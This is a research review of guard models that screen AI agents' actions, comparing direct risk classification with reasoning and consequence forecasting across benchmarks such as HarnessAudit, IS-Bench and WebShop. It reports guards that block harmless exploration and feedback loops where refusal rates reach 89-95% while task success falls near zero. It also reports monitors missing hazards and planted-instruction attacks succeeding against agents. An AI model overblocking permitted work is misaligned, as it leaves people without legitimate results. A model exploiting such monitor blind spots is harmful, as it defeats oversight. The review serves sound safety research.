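However, the guards without reasoning look like a weak baseline, because the larger one did worse than the smaller one. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) repeated the comparison on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the same examples, varying only whether the target answer included the reasoning. Over three training runs, the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

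Na's explanation is that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before the guard starts writing. When Na sampled the reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. That alone is weak evidence, because sound reasoning should also reach the same verdict every time. A classifier reading the model's internal state provides stronger evidence, since it found about the same confidence of harm early in the reasoning as at the end.

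Na notes that these benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help much, and expects it to help more with multi-step policies or tool lookups. The driver upgrade that breaks an earlier lighting setup is such a case. The result is therefore good evidence against using reasoning for routine content moderation, but weak evidence about its value for delayed harm.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

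Accuracy and F1 can hide a problem that matters more for a guard model. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without reasoning on safety classification and on detecting unsupported answers. Reasoning usually raised accuracy. On the safety tests, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.8% for an untuned Qwen2.5-32B and from 54.5% to 65.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, but fell from 80.0% to 77.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

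The order reversed when false alarms were limited to 1% of safe cases. At that limit, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 40.0% of unsafe cases without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At its normal setting, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe cases but flagged 15.3% of safe ones.

If these rates held for an agent that takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the reasoning guard at the normal setting would catch about eight of the dangerous actions and raise about 150 false alarms. At the strict setting, each guard would raise about ten false alarms, but the direct guard would catch four dangerous actions and the reasoning guard one or two.

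Before writing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To get the direct score, Chegini and colleagues supplied the start of an answer, stopped where the label belongs, and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". This gives a continuous number, such as 0.62. A designer can score many cases known to be safe and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it.

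When the model reasons before classifying a request, its argument becomes part of the input it uses to choose the label. If the argument concludes that the request seeks illegal instructions, the model will almost certainly choose "Unsafe", even if the argument is wrong. In one example, reasoning raised the probability of "Unsafe" for a safe request from 9% to 99%. Most scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while many scores without reasoning were between 0.3 and 0.7.

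The mistaken alarms also score near the top, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes many real dangers. Extreme scores would do no harm if dangerous cases still ranked above safe ones, because a threshold could then separate them. This problem differs from poor calibration, where scores don't match how often cases are dangerous (in a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the cases that score 0.9 are dangerous). A designer can correct overconfidence by mapping every 0.99 to a lower number, but this doesn't change which cases rank highest.

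A written forecast would probably have the same effect. Once the model has written that the package manager will stop working, "unsafe" is the obvious next word, even if the forecast was a guess. Averaging the score over several sampled forecasts might restore some of its gradation.

Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for using token probabilities. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, risk recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 30.6% with direct token probabilities and 16.8% with token probabilities after reasoning. With stated confidence, recall was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Models tend to repeat a few stated values, which leaves few places to put a threshold. The three fixed numbers in SafeHarness have the same drawback.

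Chegini and colleagues found two partial remedies. One was to tell QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. At the same 1% false alarm rate, this raised the model's risk recall after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one benchmark. The other was to average the direct and reasoned scores, which helped on some tasks. In detecting unsupported answers about COVID-19, recall was 26.6% for the direct score, 70.6% after reasoning and 79.2% for the average. On the safety tests with Qwen2.5-32B, though, recall was lower for the average (33.0%) than for the direct score (36.1%).

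### The experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether forecasts themselves help, a researcher would need to give one model the same cases in three conditions:

1. **Direct score.** The model reads the context and the proposed action, and the researcher immediately reads the probability of "unsafe".
2. **Reasoning without a forecast.** The model first writes, say, 100 words about what the user asked for, where the instruction came from and which policies apply. It may not describe outcomes.
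3. **Forecast, then verdict.** The model first writes 100 words about what the action would lead to.

In all three conditions, the judge should see the full context, and the researcher should read the final score the same way and set the threshold for the same false alarm rate. If reasoning and forecasting both improve on the direct score, the gain they share would come from the extra text, and any further gain from forecasting would probably come from the predicted outcome. The researcher would also have to check the reasoning for forecasts.

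The test would also need more dangerous cases than most agent benchmarks contain. Detecting a rise in risk recall from 70% to 75% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 1,250 dangerous cases per condition if each condition uses separate cases. Using the same cases in every condition would reduce that number, but the 102 unsafe trajectories in MobileRisk would probably still be too few.

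None of these studies ran all three conditions. The training comparison by Wu and colleagues comes closest. It includes answers alone, general reasoning and consequence reasoning, but it covers chat requests and does not match the two kinds of reasoning in length. The JANUS ablation covers agents, but it removes the forecast without replacing it with text of equal length. Zhao and colleagues compare direct and step-by-step prediction on the same recorded trajectories, but they also lack a condition with reasoning of equal length.

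## Tests of forecasts against what happened next

A guard can reach the right verdict from a wrong forecast, so its detection scores don't show whether its forecasts come true. Researchers can test the forecasts separately, without running an agent, by stopping a recorded trajectory partway, asking a model what comes next, and comparing its answer with the rest of the recording. Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on forecasts of danger. Other researchers have measured how well models predict ordinary next states, which is easier to score but less informative about safety.

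### Forecasting danger on recorded trajectories

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recordings from two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows in which an agent must respect permissions and limits on where information may go. IS-Bench contains household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The model receives the history, the proposed action, some safety rules and a question about one step. Step 1 is the proposed action, step 2 is the agent's next action, and so on, up to step 6 in HarnessAudit and step 3 in IS-Bench. The model outputs a yes-or-no judgement of risk, a list of the rules the action would break, and a short explanation.

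Zhao and colleagues explain the scoring with a four-step example. An agent inspects an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version containing prohibited personal identifiers, and acknowledges the status of the operation. Only the third step, publication, counts as risky. A model that expects the leak at step 2 is therefore scored as making two errors, a false alarm at step 2 and a miss at step 3, even though its warning would have been useful.

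The models answered in two modes. In Iterative mode, the model predicts what happens at each step in turn and uses those predictions to judge the later steps, which is consequence simulation. In Direct mode, it judges the requested step at once. For step 1, this amounts to direct risk classification. For later steps, it is a hybrid of the two methods, because the agent has not yet proposed the action and the model has to predict it without writing the prediction down.

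Zhao and colleagues also varied which rules the model could read. In the Full condition, it received the rules for the task at hand. In the Train-derived condition, it received constraints extracted from a training subset, to test whether they carry over to other tasks. IS-Bench also had a Generic condition, which gave only broad advice about household safety. Scoring always used the benchmark's own rules, so a model could miss a violation because it hadn't received the relevant rule.

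### Why accuracy is misleading here

The study reports accuracy, precision, risk recall and a score called risk consistency. Risk consistency is the share of actions marked as risky, either in the recording or by the model, for which the model names at least one rule that the agent actually broke.

The table shows how the scores can diverge, using invented numbers for two predictors that judge the same 100 actions, ten of which are risky. Predictor A catches four of the risky actions and names a correct rule for three of them, while predictor B catches eight and names a correct rule for all eight.

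| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions flagged | 4 | 8 |
| Risky actions missed | 6 | 2 |
| Safe actions flagged | 2 | 14 |
| Safe actions passed | 88 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |
| Precision | 67% | 36% |
| Risk recall | 40% | 80% |
| Risk consistency | 25% (3 of 12) | 33% (8 of 24) |

Predictor A is more accurate than B but misses most of the risky actions. A predictor that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, almost as accurate as A. B catches four more risky actions than A and raises twelve more false alarms, so B is the better choice if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. That would usually be true for the leaks and household accidents in these benchmarks.

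Risk consistency can't exceed recall or precision, because misses and false alarms both increase its denominator. When risk consistency falls along with recall, the model may still be identifying the right rules in the cases it detects.

### What the recordings showed

Which mode scored higher depended on the model, the metric and the step. In several models, recall and risk consistency fell sharply after step 1 while accuracy stayed fairly steady. This pattern would be expected if most later actions were safe and the models labeled nearly everything safe. The gap between high accuracy and weak recall was especially clear in IS-Bench when the model had only Train-derived or Generic rules. Full rules could improve recall without giving the highest accuracy.

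Zhao and colleagues describe one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in more detail. Of the four combinations of mode and rules on HarnessAudit, Direct mode with full rules gave the highest accuracy, precision and recall at step 1. It tied with Iterative mode on risk consistency at that step. Simulation therefore brought this model no benefit at step 1, which is the step a guard has to decide about.

At step 6 with full rules, Iterative was more accurate than Direct but had lower recall and lower risk consistency. On the same set of actions, this is possible only if Iterative avoided more false alarms than it added misses, compared with Direct. So Iterative was closer to predictor A and Direct to predictor B.

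This may be because a chain of likely events is usually uneventful, so the written continuation gives the model nothing to flag. But the models may also just have a higher threshold for answering "risky" in Iterative mode. Because they gave yes-or-no answers, Zhao and colleagues could not compare the two modes' recall at the same false alarm rate, as Chegini and colleagues did for reasoning.

Recall did not always fall at later steps. Some IS-Bench curves recovered, and Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained specifically to predict how environments respond to actions, kept fairly stable recall on HarnessAudit in Direct mode. It did so without writing out the intermediate steps, which suggests that training on outcomes can also help a model that judges risk directly, although Qwen-AgentWorld differs from the other models in other ways too. The Vanguard ablation also suggests that this training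 helps.

### One recorded future

The falling recall overstates how badly the models forecast, because each recording shows only one possible future. Suppose an agent would leak personal data in three of ten runs started from the same point. A model that estimated this risk exactly would be right most often by answering "safe", but it would then miss all three leaks and have zero recall on these cases. Later steps are more uncertain because they depend on several choices that the agent has not yet made.

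A fairer test would restart each recording many times from the same point, ask the model how likely an outcome is, and compare its probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. Such restarts are feasible in simulated environments.

The mix of cases also changes from step to step. Zhao and colleagues leave out steps past the end of a trajectory, so step 6 includes only trajectories with at least five more actions. If long trajectories contain subtler risks than short ones, recall would fall even if the models forecast equally well at every step.

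A correct forecast of later danger may not justify blocking the proposed action, either. In the publishing example, the leak at step 3 doesn't justify blocking the agent from opening the internal report at step 1, because the agent could still remove the identifiers. Before blocking an action based on a forecast, a guard would need to determine whether the danger depends on that action, for instance by comparing the forecast with one for a different action. The exact-step test doesn't measure this ability. A model could do poorly at naming the step and still identify actions that close off safe options, such as a Python upgrade that breaks other services.

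### How well models predict the next state

Researchers used simulated outcomes in safety tests before anyone had closely checked them against real ones. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes ToolEmu, a system in which a language model stands in for an agent's tools and invents their replies. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the agent failures it found would also be failures in the real world. The other 31% or so may have come from errors by the simulator or by the model that graded the results. The reviewers judged only whether the failures were realistic, which is a looser test than comparing the simulated replies with what the real tools returned.

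Yu and colleagues compared SeerGuard's predictions with real phone screens. They showed models a screen and an action, then asked yes-or-no questions about the next screen. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 70.2%, so training closed a little under half of the gap to human performance. SeerGuard's training included questions of this type, which gave it some advantage over GPT-5.1.

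A yes-or-no question also identifies what the model should check. A guard writing a free forecast has to choose which of the many changes on a screen to mention, so 76.2% probably overstates how often its forecasts contain the fact that matters.

MobileWorld, the screen-predicting model that detected danger less well than its base model, was only slightly better at prediction. It answered 71.4% of the screen questions correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the base model. The comparison therefore can't show much about how a large improvement in prediction would affect safety.

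Text environments allow a stricter test, in which the predicted reply must match the real one word for word. *From Word to World* reports results on this test for models with and without examples in the prompt, and for small models fine-tuned on records of real interactions. The environments are ALFWorld (a simulated household), SciWorld (simple science tasks), TextWorld (a text adventure), WebShop (an online shop), and StableToolBench (a collection of software tools).

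| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors, so the scores understate how well the models predict, especially in TextWorld, where many descriptions fit the same situation. Fine-tuned models outscore prompted ones partly because they have learned how each environment words its descriptions. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on tens of thousands of trajectories beats a much stronger general model in every environment. Guards such as SafePred mostly rely on prompting and work on computers and websites, which are closer to WebShop than to a simulated household.

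Forecasts are also less reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. *From Word to World* measures this by letting an agent solve tasks inside the model's simulation, replaying its actions in the real environment, and dividing the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's usual success rate there. With a SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's trajectories, the ratio was 0.76 for GPT-4o but 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on a mixture of four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini solved only about 13% of the real tasks, so its ratios are based on few successes. The pattern still matters for guards because a dangerous action is often one that a competent agent would not normally take, and a predictor trained on competent agents has few examples of such actions.

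The same paper includes a small test of forecasts before an irreversible step. In WebShop, the task ends when the agent checks out, so a wrong purchase is final. The agent first simulates the checkout and buys only if the simulation predicts success; otherwise it keeps shopping. With up to two of these checks, all seven agents completed more tasks, by 1 to 16 percentage points. More checks didn't reliably help. GPT-4-turbo gained 15.6 points with two and 7.9 with fifty. The experiment didn't test agents that reconsidered before buying without simulating the checkout, so some of the gain may come from the extra chance to shop and not from the forecast.

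### Looking right and being right

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduced both the outcome-trained model in Zhao and colleagues' test and a broader benchmark. The benchmark contains 2,170 predictions across seven areas, including web search, terminals, programming and phones. The real replies come from agents working on established benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compares each predicted reply with the real one and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness from 1 to 5. The average is then converted to a score from 0 to 100.

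The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the best overall score, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions, and 58.7 corresponds to about 3.3 out of 5 on the original scale. Web search was hardest, with a best score of 37.8, because results depend on content that changes constantly. The best scores for programming and software tool calls were around 70.

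For guards, the breakdown of the ratings is more worrying than the average. GPT-5.2 and two other models tested as judges all rated format and consistency highest and factual accuracy lowest. The predicted replies therefore look more reliable than they are, and a guard that reads one gets few clues that it is wrong. An invented file listing, for example, can have the right columns and agree with the earlier steps.

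The scoring is also lenient about some facts that can decide whether an action is safe. A predicted file must match exactly if the agent wrote it earlier, but details of the original machine, such as the versions of installed software, need only be plausible. This is reasonable, because a simulator can't know the exact version of a compiler it has never seen. But the danger in the graphics driver case comes from such a detail, so a model could score well here and still be unable to foresee a version conflict.

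*Qwen-AgentWorld* also checks predictions that agents make unprompted, using turns from a benchmark of terminal tasks in which the agent's reasoning explicitly predicted the computer's reply. These predictions matched the real reply 69.9% of the time before the agent was trained to predict environments, and 78.3% afterward. In one task, the agent had to fix a mail server that was rejecting messages. Before this training, it wrongly assumed that the server chooses a delivery route before checking whether the recipient exists, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the recipient first, and it fixed the right setting.

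These percentages cover only the turns in which the agent chose to make a prediction. An agent may make no prediction when it has no idea what will happen, so its predictions could be less accurate if a guard required one at every step.

### Where imagined outcomes go wrong

Next-state scores treat most errors alike, but different errors cause different failures in a guard and need different remedies. The simplest error is to omit a hazard from the forecast. In one HarnessAudit run, an agent requested a forecast before filing a compliance report. The predictor checked for personal data such as social security numbers, found none, and returned a risk of zero. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of a rule about access to a neighbouring case. The published account doesn't establish that the filing itself broke the rule, but the forecast contained no warning of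 the problem.

That hazard was overlooked even though it was not improbable. None of these studies documents a predictor that correctly describes the usual result but leaves out a disaster that happens once in a hundred runs, probably because nobody has looked for one. A benchmark that records one run per task will rarely include such a disaster, and if it does, the single run won't show how unlikely the disaster was.

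Predictors can also make the opposite error and forecast hazards that don't exist. When weaker open models served as SafePred's predictor, they mistook reasonable exploration for serious risk. Chen and colleagues attribute this to limited reasoning and poor knowledge of what actions lead to. Blocking exploration, such as opening a menu to see what is in it, can keep an agent from finishing its task. With one of these models, the agent completed 19 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks, three fewer than with no guard, although it broke fewer policies.

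Invented hazards are hard to detect in live use because a blocked action isn't carried out, so the forecast can't be checked. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to run a script with administrator rights, which will bring up a password prompt. The predictor forecasts that the agent will type the literal word "password" into the prompt, and SafePred blocks the action with a risk score of 0.8. The proposed commands printed in the paper don't include typing any password. Chen and colleagues count this as a success, and the agent then waited for the user, which is the right behaviour. But the script didn't run at that point, so nobody can tell whether the agent would have typed the word. Replaying blocked actions in an isolated copy of the machine would show how many such alarms are justified.

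A forecast can also start from a mistaken view of the current situation. In an IS-Bench task, an agent is about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocks the action and recommends switching off the strip first. The agent tries, but the simulator doesn't allow the strip to be switched off, so advice that is sensible in general doesn't work here. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a related weakness on a larger scale, finding that its simulations were less faithful without a detailed description of the starting state. The obvious remedy is to give the predictor more information about the environment. A larger predictor may not help if the missing fact isn't in its context.

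In WebShop, the success ratio after replay, averaged over seven agents, was 0.67 with one fine-tuned simulator and 0.76 with another, compared with about 0.9 or more in the other three environments. Supplying real search results at the start removed nearly all the loss for a GPT-4o agent. At least for that agent, the main problem seems to have been a single bad prediction, the invented list of products, on which everything later depended. Drift, in which small mistakes accumulate over many steps, could also lower the success ratio, but if errors had mostly built up that way, real results at the start should not have been enough to fix them.

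The decline in recall on HarnessAudit may be partly due to drift, but Direct mode, which has no written chain where errors can accumulate, also lost recall at later steps for several models. A researcher could isolate the effect of drift by replacing the model's predicted intermediate steps with the true ones and measuring how much recall improves.

Finally, Chen and colleagues warn that a predictive guard may forecast accurately and still misjudge risk when its safety rules are ambiguous. They mention cases in which SafePred treated on-screen signs of an attack as generic warnings and failed to separate real threats from harmless context. A guard can also misjudge an obvious hazard, as in the power strip task. After the attempt to switch off the strip failed, the agent proposed pouring again. The model identified the strip next to the mug as still live, but described the hazard as "manageable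 via pouring technique" and gave it a risk of 0.45. Scores up to 0.7 could pass, so the guard allowed the pour, which then failed the benchmark's safety check.

A better forecast would not have changed that outcome, because the forecast already described the danger. A rule against pouring water next to a live power strip would have decided the case, but the request for an overall risk score let the model discount the danger. A direct classifier with the same vague instructions could make the same mistake. With the written forecast, a developer can at least see that the model noticed the hazard and that the rule or the threshold needs fixing.

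## Experiments on whether agents use the forecasts they are given

A forecast prevents harm only if it leads the agent to choose a better action or leads a guard to block the harmful one. Zhao and colleagues tested both possibilities with live agents, then altered the forecasts to see how much their content mattered.

### No forecast, an optional forecast or a blocking forecast

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash as agents under each of three conditions. The agent had no forecast (No Prediction), a predictor it could consult or ignore (Prediction-Informed), or a gate that blocked any eligible action the predictor rated too risky (Prediction-Constrained). After a block, the agent read the feedback and proposed a replacement, which the gate also checked. In the main comparison, the agent and the predictor were the same model.

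The baseline is an unguarded agent, so these results do not compare consequence simulation with direct risk classification.

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, which Liu, Guo and colleagues built from 210 harmless requests in eight fields, including finance and healthcare (*Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, 2026). The safety score subtracts a penalty each time the agent uses a forbidden tool, opens records outside its remit or passes on private information, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect safety score. To avoid rewarding inaction, Liu and colleagues multiply the safety score by a weighted combination of other scores, with task completion given 70% of the weight. Zhao and colleagues report safety and completion separately.

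For the household tasks in IS-Bench, "safe success" is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Forecast | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench task success | IS-Bench safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 76.81 | 83.63 | 77.64% | 22.98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Optional | 73.40 | 84.42 | 77.64% | 24.22% |
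| Qwen3.5-27B | Blocking | 85.10 | 82.41 | 77.64% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | None | 69.51 | 88.07 | 96.18% | 20.38% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Optional | 70.12 | 88.21 | 96.80% | 20.00% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Blocking | 72.20 | 88.16 | 92.55% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 64.41 | 85.69 | 98.68% | 28.29% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Optional | 62.54 | 84.22 | 96.64% | 28.86% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Blocking | 74.50 | 77.26 | 94.23% | 21.15% |
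| GPT-5.6-Terra | None | 72.51 | 89.81 | 97.50% | 27.50% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Optional | 75.12 | 83.31 | 95.00% | 22.00% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Blocking | 78.29 | 85.15 | 94.00% | 26.00% |

On HarnessAudit, blocking raised the safety score of every model, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion barely changed for Gemini and fell by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra and 8.4 for GLM. Multiplying average safety by average completion roughly approximates the benchmark's combined score, and by that measure blocking was the best condition for all four models. Qwen's score rose from 64.2 to 70.1, but GPT-5.6-Terra's only from 65.1 to 66.7. Zhao and colleagues are right that more involvement doesn't always bring more safety, but their results show a real benefit from blocking on this benchmark. Blocking also used several times as many tokens.

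The optional forecast had a much smaller effect, changing safety by between −3.4 and +2.6 points. Some of that is probably chance, because Zhao and colleagues measured the unguarded Qwen agent three times, for comparisons with different predictors, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. But the drop for Qwen looks real because it recurred with the other predictors, at 5.9 points when Gemini wrote the optional forecasts and 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. With blocking, forecasts from Gemini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than the 8.3 it gained from its own forecasts.

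The IS-Bench results are mixed, and most of the differences may mean little. Qwen's rates correspond to 37, 39 and 36 safe successes in 161 runs. Gemini's rate is 12.6 points higher with blocking than without a forecast, possibly because fewer runs were scored. Its percentages fit 31 safe successes in 94 scored runs with blocking and 32 in 157 without a forecast, so blocking brought no gain if the missing runs were mostly failures.

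### How often agents consulted the forecast

When agents on HarnessAudit could choose whether to request a forecast, Qwen did so in 47% of runs, Gemini in 44%, GLM in 42% and GPT-5.6-Terra in 25%. After doing so, the agents changed their proposed action 88% to 95% of the time. But the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one was 12.5% for Qwen, 20% for Gemini, 16.7% for GLM and zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

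These rates have different denominators, so they can't be multiplied to find the share of runs that a forecast made safer. The correction rates may also be based on very few cases. Every non-zero correction rate, including the two from IS-Bench, equals one over a small whole number, such as 1/8 or 1/5, as it would if only one action had been corrected.

Agents consulted the predictor less often in the household tasks, in 16% of runs for Gemini, 7% for Qwen and under 1% for GLM. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available, so the drop came from chance or from the extra instructions about the tool. That drop is larger than several of the differences in the table that one might otherwise credit to forecasting.

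### Altering the forecast

Zhao and colleagues next kept the gate and changed what the predictor returned. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains personal identifiers. The real feedback would warn of the disclosure and recommend removing them. The five altered versions would do the following:

| Version | Explanation | Risk judgment | Risk score | Rules and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
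| Empty | Removed | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Irrelevant | Replaced, for example by a remark about folders in the workspace | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Corrupt | Key words turned into random characters | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Filler | Replaced by empty phrases of similar length | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Full Inversion | Reversed | Reversed | Moved across the threshold | Changed to match |

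A sixth version ran the proposed action in a sandbox instead of using the predictor and produced feedback by checking the real result against the available safety rules.

The table below shows the main HarnessAudit results for the Qwen agent. The last column is a rough combined score, calculated as safety times completion, divided by 100.

| Feedback | Safety | Completion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
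| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Real forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 66.3 |

Agents scored 3.46 points higher on safety and 10.49 points lower on completion when given irrelevant text instead of the real forecast. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions, since safety still improves when the content is useless.

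The results show that Qwen's safety score did not depend on the explanation, but they do not show that the verdict was unnecessary. In the Empty, Irrelevant and Filler versions, the predictor still assessed the action and its original risk judgment was kept, so the gate still blocked actions based on a real verdict. The Corrupt version also kept the score. The agent in the example would learn nothing about identifiers, but it still couldn't publish them. The results also do not show whether a direct verdict, made without any forecast, would have worked as well.

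Without the explanation, agents were safer but completed fewer tasks. An agent that is told only that its action is unacceptable doesn't learn how to fix it, which would account for the lower completion. Unfinished work could also account for the added safety, because an agent that gives up on publishing a report has fewer chances to break a rule.

The missing risk score may also have contributed. The gate normally compares the score with a threshold (0.7 in one published run), but without the score it presumably relied on the yes-or-no judgment. An action that the predictor called risky but scored at 0.5 could then pass with the real forecast and fail in the Irrelevant version, making the guard stricter for reasons unrelated to the forecast text.

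Most actions in these tasks are safe, so the Full Inversion gate, which reverses each verdict, blocks most of what the agent tries, and the agent rarely gets far enough to do damage. Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety in this version but 4.7 on completion. Inversion made the system nearly useless, so the high safety score doesn't show that the verdict is irrelevant.

Altering the explanation affected the other two models differently. For GLM, the Empty, Irrelevant and Corrupt versions raised safety and lowered completion, much as irrelevant text did for Qwen. For Gemini, all three lowered both scores compared with the real forecast, so at least one agent did better with an intact explanation. It would be easier to test whether agents read the forecasts in the optional version, where no gate acts on the verdict, but Zhao and colleagues did not alter the forecasts in that condition. Researchers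 could test the verdict by keeping the gate and blocking the same share of actions at random.

### Explanations from a direct classifier

In an experiment by Mou and colleagues, giving an agent a classifier's analysis along with its safety rating clearly mattered. They returned the output of their TS-Guard classifier to a Qwen2.5-14B agent, which could then reconsider. The agent received the full output, including the analysis, in one version and only the safety rating in the other.

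| Feedback to the agent | Attack success, planted instructions | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| Rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

The rating alone provided most of the protection, but the explanation cut the remaining attacks by almost three-quarters and helped the agent finish its legitimate work. This fits the Qwen result on HarnessAudit. An agent needs to know what is wrong if it makes the decision itself instead of having a gate enforce the verdict. However, TS-Guard's explanation doesn't have to include a forecast. Telling an agent that an instruction came from an attacker may be more useful than predicting the consequences of following it.

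A guard's advice that works in one system may not work in another. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes TRIAD, a framework that also feeds guard findings back to an agent. With TS-Guard as the guard, few attacks succeeded, but refusal rates reached 89% under direct attacks and 95% under planted instructions, and task success fell to 1.3% and 0.6%, respectively. Direct classifiers, too, can therefore lead to high safety with almost no completed work.

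### Feedback from a real run

Qwen was about as safe with sandbox feedback as with its own forecasts, scoring 84.7 and 85.1 respectively, but its completion score was slightly lower with sandbox feedback. Zhao and colleagues take the remaining violations as evidence that a correct assessment of one action does not keep the whole trajectory safe.

It is less clear that the agent was at fault. The gate also tested later actions in a sandbox before they ran, so it should have checked any action that caused a violation at a later step. A violation could still get through if the action was not eligible for checking, or if the available checks missed something that the benchmark's hidden audit caught. Either would be a gap in the guard's coverage that a more attentive agent wouldn't close.

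Gemini's results suggest that better evidence can help a great deal. When sandbox feedback replaced its own forecasts, its safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. With the same change, GLM's safety score fell from 74.5 to 73.8 and its completion score rose from 77.3 to 78.6. Gemini was also the agent whose scores both fell when its explanations were removed or damaged, so the content of the feedback seems to have mattered for it.

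### Zero risk as confirmation

The published traces suggest one possible reason why optional forecasts made Qwen less safe. In three HarnessAudit runs, an agent prepared an action, queried the predictor about it, received a risk score of zero and carried out the action as planned. One of these runs was the compliance filing in which the predictor checked for personal data and found none.

In another, an agent was appealing to a platform to restore a video. It took the zero to mean that all the conditions for its appeal were met, although the feedback also included a request for a safer next action. The benchmark recorded an access violation during that run. In the third, the agent took the score as support for publishing a prepared statement. Earlier checks had already supported publication, and the run had no violations.

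A forecast used this way can do harm without changing the agent's choice, by making a further check seem unnecessary. But these are selected examples, and they don't establish that any of the agents would have checked further without the zero-risk forecast. A direct classifier that wrongly labels an action "safe" could give an agent the same false reassurance. Giving agents a zero-risk message at random, regardless of what they proposed, would measure its effect on further checking.

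In an earlier study, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use a simulator. These agents also sought confirmation, tending to ask about a single guess instead of comparing several. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could entrench the error. The researchers suggest having the agent propose several possibilities and simulate each one.

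### Agents with an accurate simulator

Qian and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on four kinds of agent task: crossing a grid without falling, navigating a scene, handling objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes into place. Depending on the condition, the agent didn't know about the simulator, could choose to try an action in it first, or was told it must simulate before acting. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so poor predictions can't explain the results.

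| Agent | Success without simulator | Optional simulator | Required simulation | Episodes with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
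| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Optional access to simulation lowered average success for six models, left one unchanged and raised it slightly for the two GPT-5 models. All nine did worse when simulation was required. Qian and colleagues attribute the declines to poor judgement about when to simulate and how to use the result. Agents often repeated actions or replanned without making progress.

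The turn limit probably caused part of the drop in performance. Agents had 15 turns, and each simulated action uses one in the published procedure. When simulation was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left about two real actions per episode. Its 4% success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether it understood the forecasts. A guard that doesn't use the agent's turns would avoid this problem.

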